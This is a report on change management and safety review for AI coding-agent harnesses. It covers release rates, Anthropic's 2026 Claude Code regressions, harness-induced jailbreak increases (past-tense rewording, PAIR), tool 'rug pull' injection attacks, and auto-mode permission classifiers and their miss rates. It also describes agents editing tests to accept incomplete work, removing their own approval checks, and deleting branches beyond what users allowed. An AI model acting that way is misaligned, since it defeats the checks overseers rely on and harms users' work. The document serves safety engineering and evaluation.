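# Change management and safety review for agent harness updates

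## What an agent harness is and how it changes

An AI agent is a language model together with a harness, which is everything around the model that lets it act. The model by itself only produces text. The harness includes the standing instructions, the tools, the permission rules, the handling of memory and the loop that keeps the agent going. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses for programming. A developer types a task in ordinary English, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, often on the developer's own machine.

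Companies revise harnesses much more often than they retrain models, and a revision can change what an agent does even when the model stays the same. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that users usually blame the model when they see worse behaviour after an update. Change management is the engineering practice of deciding on, testing, recording and, where necessary, undoing changes to a system in use. Safety review is narrower and asks whether a change could lead to harm. How far it should extend to harnesses depends on what a harness does and how changes to it reach people.

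### One task through the agent loop

According to Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it, sends back the results and repeats until the work is finished. This cycle is the agent loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces it through a small job, a developer's request to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

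The harness includes that sentence in a prompt, the full text that the model will read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of the Codex prompt in order. The prompt starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a set of general instructions. It then describes the sandbox, the operating-system boundary that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and gives rules on when to ask for permission. Any standing instructions from the user or the project follow, then a note of the current folder and finally the developer's sentence. "System prompt" is the usual name for the standing instructions that a harness places before the user's messages.

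Then the harness makes its first model call. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. Joshi calls such a reply "a request, not a decision". The harness checks it against its permission rules, which let some actions run at once, hold others for a human's approval and block the rest. If the request is refused, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries something else or reports that it cannot go on. If the request is approved, the harness runs the command through the operating system. The command has no effect on the machine until then. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, likewise says that nothing on disk changes until the harness runs the tool.

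Three tests fail. The harness adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole history. The second reply is a request to read two files. The third is a request to edit `auth.ts` and rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth contains a sentence for the developer and no tool request, so the loop ends.

The model chose every step in this example. The harness determined whether the test command needed approval, how much of the output came back and how much of the earlier conversation the model could still see. This last factor matters more in longer jobs, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Codex handles this limit through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set threshold. Changing the compaction step therefore changes what information the agent has in every long job.

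### Scaffold, harness and a confusing namesake

Some authors distinguish between a "scaffold" and a "harness". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, report a usage in which the scaffold is what engineers assemble before the run: the system prompt, the tool definitions and the list of subagents, which are agents that another agent can start. The harness is then the runtime that executes these. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, instead uses "scaffold" for the structural code, such as the loop, and "harness" for the finished product that contains it.

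Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction between scaffold and harness because a running harness keeps reassembling and extending the scaffold's contents, so the two phases overlap. People who review updates have a more practical reason to use "harness" for both. A reworded tool description and a rewritten loop can arrive in the same download, and either can change the agent's behavior. A reviewer who looked only at the runtime would miss the change to the tool description.

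An evaluation harness runs a finished agent on a set of test tasks and scores the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes it from an agent harness by timing, since the agent harness works during the task and the evaluation harness measures after the agent has finished.

### The parts that can change

Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight parts. Four shape what the agent can do: the planning of steps, the context and memory the model receives, the tools, and the persistent instructions about how to work. Two more, the sandbox and the permission rules, limit what it can do. Another is the checks and logs people use to judge the agent's work, and the last handles retries, timeouts and saved progress.

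The sandbox and permissions are treated separately because each can fail while the other holds. A command can stay inside its sandbox and still delete work it had no authority to delete, and a strict approval rule won't stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Readers therefore learn little from a release note that reports a change to "security" without naming which part changed.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues based their ten-part division on the March 2026 source code of five harnesses. One part is the layer that formats messages to the model and interprets its replies. They found that the security layer varied most. Codex isolates commands on macOS, Linux and Windows, whereas OpenCode, an open-source harness from Anomaly, relies on permission checks and has no runtime sandbox. Loosening an approval rule would therefore be riskier in OpenCode, because no sandbox would limit what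 a wrongly approved command could do.

### How a change arrives

The most familiar way to update a harness is a client release, a new version of the program on the user's machine. Users can see the version number and, if the harness is open source, read the code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues point out that Claude Code's public repository holds issue reports but not the full source.

Automatic updating delivers the same release without any action by the user. According to Anthropic's *Advanced setup*, Claude Code's standard installation checks for new versions at startup and while running, downloads them in the background and switches to them at the next launch. It follows the "latest" channel unless the user picks "stable", which runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. By default, users have to manually upgrade installations made through package managers such as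 Homebrew. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that most command-line coding agents either update themselves or press the user to upgrade. Users can see the new version number, but they have to think to check it.

A change made through a server-side switch is even harder to trace. The company changes a value on its own servers, and programs already in use pick it up. Claude Code fetches such switches, called feature flags, and Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists the features that stop working when a user turns off the fetching. Because the program on disk stays the same, its version number need not change, and a user may notice only that the agent behaves differently. Server-side changes can also make bugs harder for the company's own engineers to diagnose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug that engineers could not reproduce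 at first, partly because of a server-side experiment on internal users.

Prompt edits change the text that the model reads. Whether a user can see an edit depends on where the text is stored. Codex keeps its model-specific instructions in a public repository and ships them inside the client, so anyone can compare versions. According to Bolin, however, the system message at the top of the prompt comes from OpenAI's server. An edit can be as small as the two sentences Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026 to limit the length of replies. Anthropic removed them on 20 April because, together with other prompt changes, they had hurt the quality of the agent's code.

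The maker, users and employers can all change a harness through its settings. The maker chooses the defaults, which apply to users who have not chosen a setting themselves. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It explained the change in a dialog inside the product and later made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. Users can edit their own settings files, which are easy to read. Employers can also set values centrally. Anthropic says Claude Code collects an administrator's settings at its next startup or in an hourly check. According to Anthropic's *managed settings*, most changes reach a running session without a restart. Certain sensitive changes, such as a new hook (a script that runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop), wait until the developer accepts a dialog.

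Finally, a harness can change through other companies' software. Many harnesses connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, and that Codex's sandbox does not cover these tools, which must supply their own safeguards. Gertler and colleagues describe a "rug pull" attack that exploits such changes, in which a tool passes vetting and then changes but is still trusted. The harness maker has released nothing in this case, so the user would get no warning from the harness's version number or release notes.

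Gertler and colleagues point out that agents increasingly write parts of their own harness. They describe a possible sequence in which an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each edit looks minor, but together they remove both the check on the work and the limit on the agent's authority.

A version number identifies only the program on the user's disk. To explain an incident, an investigator would also need to know which flags, server-side text, local settings and outside tools were in use when the agent acted.

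### How fast harnesses change

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026 and compared them with two established developer tools, Microsoft's code editor VS Code and the command-line program GitHub CLI. A commit is one recorded change to the code. The last column shows their median review times for changes that developers proposed, converted from days to hours.

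| Program | Releases per week | Commits per release | Median review time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 13.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 421.4 | 0.7 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 52.2 | 39.1 |

The harness projects differ from VS Code mainly in how many commits go into each release. VS Code gathers about 420 commits before it ships, while the harness projects ship after 7 to 14. The figures do not show that the harness projects write code more hastily or review it less carefully, since VS Code takes in more commits a day (47.9) than any of the five harnesses and has the shortest median review in the table. Small releases make faults easier to trace, because an engineer has fewer commits to check. They also leave less time between a change entering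 the code and someone running it.

The raw counts overstate how many releases most people receive. Google's *Gemini CLI releases* describes a weekly schedule in which code moves from a nightly build to a preview and then, on a Tuesday, to the stable version. A user on the stable channel therefore gets about one planned release a week, plus urgent fixes, rather than ten. Qwen Code's 288 releases fall to about 43 when nightly and other pre-release builds are excluded. That is roughly 1.5 a week over the project's 201 days, still about twice the rate of VS Code. In a separate experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 of these 43 releases against a single fixed model.

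The sample also leans towards busy projects, as the study acknowledges, and leaves out closed products such as Claude Code. Anthropic's version numbers hint at a similar pace there. A fix on 10 April 2026 was numbered 2.1.101, and by 20 April the version was 2.1.116.

### The vocabulary of release

A regression is behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it. An agent can regress by becoming slower, more expensive or less careful.

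In a staged rollout, the maker releases an update to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. A soak period is a fixed time that an update must run at limited scale before wider release. Google's *Release confidence strategy* sets a soak period for Gemini CLI, though it doesn't use the term. Maintainers must use each preview themselves for at least a week before it can become the stable version.

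Rollback means returning to an earlier version or setting after an update has shipped. Anthropic rolled back its lower default effort setting on 7 April 2026, 34 days after introducing it.

Version pinning means choosing to stay on one harness version instead of updating automatically. Claude Code users can install a specific version and turn off automatic updates. Anthropic also lets organisations set a range of approved versions, and the program will not start if its version is outside that range. Pinning fixes only the client version, so server-side switches and outside tools can still change.

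At ten releases a week, or even one or two, developers could not give each harness update the weeks of testing that a new model might receive. For most updates, such as a new colour scheme in the terminal, that effort would be wasted because the change puts nobody at risk. But two sentences added to a system prompt made Claude Code perform worse, so the size of an edit is evidently a poor guide to its effect. This leaves the question of which harness changes, if any, need their own review.

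## How a harness update changes behaviour when the model stays the same

A harness update can cause a quality regression, in which the agent fixes fewer bugs, loses track of what it was doing or costs more to run. It can also cause a safety regression, in which the agent behaves harmfully more often, such as by obeying an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file or answering a request that the model alone would refuse. Companies and researchers have measured quality across harness versions far more often than safety. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which published an account on 23 April 2026 of what went wrong with Claude Code that spring.

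### Three changes to Claude Code

Users had complained for weeks that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and erratic decline. At first, the company could not distinguish the reports from the normal variation in user feedback.

The earliest change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and lasted from 4 March to 7 April. Higher effort generally produces better answers but takes longer. After Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6 in February with the default at high, some users found that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The engineers therefore knew about the trade-off but misjudged how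 users would value it.

On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to reduce the cost of resuming interrupted sessions. The harness keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history so that, at each later step, Claude can see why it made its earlier edits. Resending this history with every request is expensive, so Anthropic caches recently used prompts to make repeat requests cheaper. After a period of inactivity the cache drops the prompt, and the next request costs the full price. Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, to shorten that full-price request.

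Once a session had passed the one-hour mark, the code repeated the deletion on every later request, so Anthropic's servers kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the deletion removed even the reasoning behind the step in progress. The agent carried on with less and less record of why it was doing what it did, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The deletions also made the cache useless for these sessions, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

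The third change was the pair of sentences on reply length, which shipped with Opus 4.7 and stayed in the system prompt from 16 to 20 April. They set limits of 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final reply. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, and the sentences were one of several measures against this. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations on a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the sentences immediately. The Opus 4.6 result is more telling because users had been running that model since February and only the text around it was new. Anthropic did not publish the size of the evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points.

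### Why the checks missed them, and what Anthropic promised

The caching bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own staff, who use Claude Code daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that opened a fresh session would not trigger it. The server-side experiment on internal users made the bug harder to diagnose, and so did a change in how the program displays the model's thinking. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

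Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, estimated that he spends more time in idle sessions than in new ones. He had eleven idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, which describes them as a corner case. A test suite based on Anthropic's idea of typical use would have covered little of his work.

After finding the bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to examine, and one success isn't enough to estimate how many bugs the reviewer would miss or how many false alarms it would raise in normal use.

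Anthropic said it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue the line-by-line ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told its developers to restrict model-specific instructions to the model they target. More of its staff will use the exact public build instead of a version with features under test. Anthropic will also give its code reviewer more of the surrounding code and release the improved version to customers. Any change that could "trade off against intelligence" will go through a soak period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout. The company also opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

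All of these controls concern quality, and the soak period and gradual rollout apply only if someone sees in advance that a change might make the agent less capable. An engineer would probably have seen this for the effort setting, but the caching change looked like a pure saving and might well have gone out without either control. A change that loosened a permission rule would not trigger them, since it need not make the agent less capable.

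There is little public evidence on whether Anthropic has kept these promises, most of which concern internal practice that outsiders cannot inspect. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, from the software news site InfoQ, reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. However, the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", do not match the two sentences Anthropic withdrew. The user may have found older instructions that Anthropic never said it would remove, so the report is weak evidence of a broken promise.

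InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her figures fit the causes Anthropic identified, but they come from ordinary use, where the tasks, the models and the harness all vary at once. To isolate the harness's effect, researchers have to keep the model and the tasks the same.

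### Thirty-five releases with one model

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, with the same model. They hosted the open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that it could not be updated without their knowledge. They ran each release on the same 50 tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent resolves a task only if its fix passes all the project's tests.

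The share of tasks resolved averaged 30.5% across releases and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant trend. One of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, reached the top of the range. Costs, however, trended upward. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. Average use per task rose about 70%, from about 391,000 tokens in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The starting prompt had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. These increases compound because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, and they would account for part of the rise.

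A single release could sharply change how many tokens the agent used. Version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code came out one day after version 0.1.4 and resolved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Ben Sghaier and colleagues point to two of the six code changes in that release. One rewrote the tools the agent uses to search a codebase, and the other altered how tool results go back to the model. Both passed the project's more than 300 automated tests, which check whether the program works but don't run the agent on sample programming tasks or set a limit on token use.

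The experiment is less informative about small differences between neighbouring releases. Each of the 50 tasks accounts for two points of a run's score, and about one task in eight came out differently when the researchers reran the same release. A regression of around 3%, the size that Anthropic found, would be indistinguishable from this noise. The flat trend therefore does not show that all 35 releases were equally good. The researchers also left out v0.0.11, in which a bug had disabled much of the agent's access to tools, so the figures omit a serious regression from the same period.

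Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The 52% rise in token use at version 0.1.5 appears as 139% in the discussion, and version 0.5.0 resolves 27% of tasks in one passage and 32.5% in another. These discrepancies don't undermine the finding that cost increased over the long run, because it doesn't depend on any one release, but the paper's accounts of individual releases call for more caution.

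The paper's ranking of components also calls for caution. Ben Sghaier and colleagues name the layer that formats messages to the model and interprets its replies, and the handling of context, as the two riskiest components to change. When additions to the message layer outweighed deletions, the new release tended to resolve fewer tasks than the one before. Growth in context handling was associated with higher token use. Both results are plausible, because these components determine what the model reads. But ten components, nine measures of change and three measures of quality allow up to 270 correlations in each of the paper's two analyses. At the usual 5% threshold, 270 correlations would produce about 13 apparent findings by chance alone, and the paper lists five in one analysis and six in the other. It describes a correction for multiple testing, but the significance values it reports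 match the uncorrected ones. The ranking is a reasonable guess about where to look first, but it should not be used to decide which updates skip review.

The experiment covers one harness and one model, and the paper notes that a model that follows instructions better might handle longer prompts. The experiment also does not measure harm, which would require a different kind of experiment.

### Science harnesses and harmful requests

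In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests when researchers build an agent around it. They put each of four OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna) into five harnesses for chemistry and biology: CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, Biomni, STELLA and DrugAgent. They then gave each agent, and each model on its own, 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic.

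The researchers submitted every request under four conditions: as written, framed as a question from a scientist, rephrased in the past tense (a known way of weakening refusals), and using PAIR, an adaptive attack that keeps rewording the request based on the model's previous answers.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that draw a harmful answer. For the first three conditions, Lee and colleagues sampled three answers to each request and counted a success if any of the three was harmful. For PAIR they judged the best three attempts from one search. The effect of the harness is then a simple difference, in percentage points:

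ΔASR = ASR of the model in the harness − ASR of the model alone

A positive value means that the harness made harmful answers more common. The pairings below show how widely the effect varied.

| Model and harness | Condition | Model alone | In the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, DrugAgent | As written | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2, Biomni | As written | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, STELLA | As written | 2% | 2% |
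| GPT-6-Luna, DrugAgent | As written | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, ChemToolAgent | Past tense | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, CACTUS | Adaptive attack | 2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2, CACTUS | Adaptive attack | 56% | 36% |

The rise from 2% to 72% is the largest in the study. It looks somewhat bigger because any one of three answers counts. Averaged over single attempts, the rate rose from 1.3% to 50%, which is still a large change for a model with the same weights.

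Across all 80 combinations of model, harness and condition, the success rate rose in 54, fell in 15 and stayed the same in 11. Many of the smaller changes amount to one or two requests out of 50. The results were most consistent under the adaptive attack, where the rate rose in 19 of 20 pairings. DrugAgent raised the rate for direct requests by 70 points with GPT-5.2, by 46 with GPT-5.5 and not at all with GPT-6-Luna. A harness that looks harmless with one model may therefore be quite harmful with another, and safety results for the model or the harness alone are a poor guide to how safe the pair is.

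Lee and colleagues tried to find the cause of the increase by switching components off. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 in STELLA gave harmful answers to 54% of requests with all components on, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. Biomni's rate went from 56% to 60% without its tools. Most of the increase remained in each case. The instructions and the sequence of model calls therefore seem the most likely causes, but the researchers did not test these separately and say they do not yet know which parts are responsible.

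The study has some ordinary weaknesses. GPT-5.5 judged whether answers were harmful, no chemist checked whether the answers would work, and each adaptive attack ran only once. A more important limitation for anyone who reviews updates is that Lee and colleagues compare a harness with no harness, which is a much larger change than moving from one version to the next. They show that the software around a model can undo its refusals, but not how often a weekly release does so. Their recommendation to repeat safety tests whenever the system instructions, tools or control logic change is a sensible precaution, but it goes beyond their data.

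### What quality results can and cannot say about safety

A model's refusal to help an attacker, like its skill at fixing a bug, depends on the text it receives. Anthropic's two sentences and Qwen Code's rewritten search tools both changed that text, or what the model did with it, in ways their developers did not foresee or catch in testing. Updates like these can probably affect safety as well as competence, so the evidence about quality is also reason for concern about safety.

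The caching bug suggests one way the first sort of failure could lead to the second. It deleted the model's reasoning but not the user's messages. A restriction the developer had typed would therefore have stayed in context, but a precaution the model had worked out for itself, such as not touching a folder that held the only copy of some data, could have been lost. Anthropic reports no such harm, so this remains a possibility.

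Quality scores are still a poor substitute for safety scores, because the two can move independently. Lee and colleagues also gave their agents 50 difficult science questions. GPT-5.2 on its own answered 62% correctly. In ChemToolAgent, its score rose to 68%, but its rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 2% to 20%. In DrugAgent, its score fell to 28% and the harmful rate rose to 72%. In STELLA, its score rose to 76% and the harmful rate did not change. A reviewer who saw only the science scores would have approved ChemToolAgent along with STELLA.

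*HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, also found that a model's behaviour varied with its harness. Attacks on the same model succeeded more than four times as often in some harnesses as in others. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, agents often behaved unsafely while still completing the task. Like the chemistry study, the benchmark compared different harnesses rather than versions of one harness.

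In the Qwen Code experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues call the security component a consistently safe part to modify, meaning that fixes there were associated with lower token use and fewer tool calls. They did not measure whether the agent became easier to attack. An update that removed a permission check could easily improve both figures, since the agent would spend fewer turns working around refusals.

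The quality evidence supports the claim that harness updates can change behaviour substantially and without warning, and that conventional software tests will often miss the change. It gives no estimate of how many updates make an agent less safe, or by how much.

### Safety from one version to the next

The most direct test comes from an appendix to *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attack methods. *ASEval* studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on the user's own computer with access to files, the web and the command line. The main experiments used version 2026.3.12. Later releases tightened the isolation of the agent's workspace and began to mark tool results as untrusted, a defence against prompt injection. *ASEval* therefore repeated 726 of its attack cases on version 2026.4.11 with the same two models, running each case three times. An AI judge decided whether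 the agent had carried out the harmful action. The judge had agreed with a human annotator on 193 of 200 sampled runs.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of cases in which the attack worked at least once fell from 60.5% to 56.5% after the update. With Qwen3.5-35B, that share stayed at 77.7%, and the share in which the attack worked all three times rose from 43.7% to 46.8%. Ma and colleagues conclude that hardening the harness helps only when the model already has some awareness of security. Two models are weak evidence for that, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Its figures for the older version also differ by up to about two points between the main text and the appendix. For Qwen3.5-35B, the share of cases in which the attack worked at least twice is 62.8% in one place and 60.5% in the other. The newer version scored 62.3%, so the update made this measure slightly better or slightly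 worse, depending on which baseline is right.

The most cautious reading is that a month of releases with deliberate security improvements made little difference to these attacks. The experiment did not test the more worrying case, in which an update meant to improve speed or brevity accidentally weakens safety.

*ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) covers more versions but provides less information about safety. Xiao ran four models on four OpenClaw releases, with three attempts at each of 68 fixed office-style tasks, and found that the same model's results depended on the release. The score multiplies correctness and efficiency by a safety factor, so a severe violation lowers the whole result. This is a sensible way to rank agents, but a lower overall score may reflect either a less careful agent or a less competent one.

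Reviewers who test each update by itself can miss failures that updates cause in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for pairs of updates that are safe separately but unsafe together. In one example, a bank's agent follows a rule that members of an authorised group may use the accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Together they give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to use.

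The researchers kept the model fixed (Qwen3-32B) and automatically generated updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, they tested the original harness, each update alone and both together. They counted only pairs where the original harness and each update alone were safe, and where each update left the agent able to do its task. On simulated banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, 22 of 157 such pairs were unsafe when combined. On two other benchmarks, the figures were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were combined, with every single update and every pair safe.

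Zhang and colleagues found 43 pairs of updates that were unsafe together, but a reviewer who tested each update only against the original harness would have approved both updates in every pair. The rates differ too much between benchmarks to suggest a general figure, and software generated the updates for an experiment, so they were not releases of a commercial harness. Anthropic found a similar pattern in the spring of 2026, when its brevity instruction did damage in combination with other prompt changes.

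## Permission defaults

A new default in a harness affects everyone who never chose a setting, including people who don't know the setting exists, while a new option affects only those who find it and switch it on. Most people who are moved to a new default keep it, as most Claude Code users did when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort.

The permission mode, which sets how much an agent can do without asking, is the default that most directly affects safety. In August 2026 Anthropic changed this default in Claude Code so that a model, instead of the user, now reviews most risky actions. Vonk had already chosen the new mode, but pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who never thought about the setting.

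### Five ways to control an agent's actions

Under manual approval, the harness asks the user before taking an action that could do harm. This leaves the decision to the person who knows the project best. The weakness of manual approval is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026 and 97% by its count in August. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls in a one-week sample, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

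Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic concedes this, but adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them and only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap may mean that users read permission requests less carefully, but a plan also gives them much more to disagree with.

Users can reduce prompts by writing allow-rules, which let matching commands run without asking. A rule for `npm test` permits little, but a rule for every command that starts with `python` permits nearly everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a broad rule like the Python one,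 but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so it works even when nobody is watching. But it requires upkeep, because a task that needs the network or another machine has to leave the sandbox, and somebody has to configure each exception.

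A permission classifier is a model that approves or blocks actions in place of a human. It doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge an action, and it can use only the information the harness gives it.

Finally, a bypass mode removes the prompts and nearly all the checks. Claude Code's version is named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, yet Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In Kiro the share was 13.4%. A strict default can therefore drive some users to a setting with almost no protection, which is the best argument for offering an intermediate setting.

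### What users get if they choose nothing

*Harness Engineering*, the study of eleven coding agents, found permission systems ranging from almost no controls to several layers of them. The defaults differ considerably even among well-known products.

| Harness | Starting point for a user who has not chosen | Review by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version 2.1.283 or later | Auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code | On by default |
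| Codex, as of May 2026 | Sandbox with no network access; the user approves exceptions | Optional |
| Kiro, as of November 2026 | The user approves many actions | Optional |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex sandbox normally confines the agent to the current workspace. Users can hand their approval prompts to a second agent called Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this agent examines only actions the sandbox doesn't already permit. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex had to stop and ask the user in only three cases.

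Claude Code's sandbox is separate from its permission modes, and users can combine the two. Without the sandbox, an action that skips the classifier runs with neither safeguard. Two products that both advertise model review can therefore expose users to different risks from actions the model doesn't review.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as an optional research preview for Team customers. Manual approval remained the default, which Anthropic described as "purposefully conservative". The company opened auto mode to all users on 10 July.

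Anthropic described the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, dated 25 March. The design was mainly meant to prevent overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. The company's internal log includes incidents in which one agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction and another tried to run migrations against a production database.

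The March design sorted actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covered actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with any action that the user's own narrow rules allowed. Claude Code set aside broad allow-rules, such as those for Python, on entering auto mode.
- **Tier 2** covered edits to files inside the project folder. They ran without review, on the reasoning that developers can inspect and undo them through version control, which keeps a history of the code.
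- **Tier 3** covered everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the starting of subagents. These actions went to the classifier.

The classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in two stages. The first was a fast filter that gave a one-word answer and had instructions to block when in doubt. Any action it allowed ran without further review. When it blocked an action, the same model reviewed that action again, this time reasoning step by step. Most actions cleared the filter, so the slower stage added little overhead.

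Anthropic gave the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withheld the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. The agent therefore could not argue for its action, and hostile text in a web page could not reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may lack facts it needs. For example, if an agent looks up a job number and then cancels that job, the classifier cannot tell whose job it was. A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent.

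After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic measured the classifier's false positives, which are harmless actions it blocks, and its false negatives, which are dangerous actions it lets through.

| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
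|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the needless interruptions, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught, a tradeoff Anthropic made knowingly. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

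In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated such a request as permission for one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

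The company called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action by hand. This mattered less while the mode was optional, since careful reviewers could leave it off.

### The change of default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Team administrators who had set a different default centrally kept it, as did users who had saved their own, though some of those users would see a single prompt asking whether to switch. Auto mode stayed optional on Enterprise plans, on the Claude API and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to change those defaults within about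 a month.

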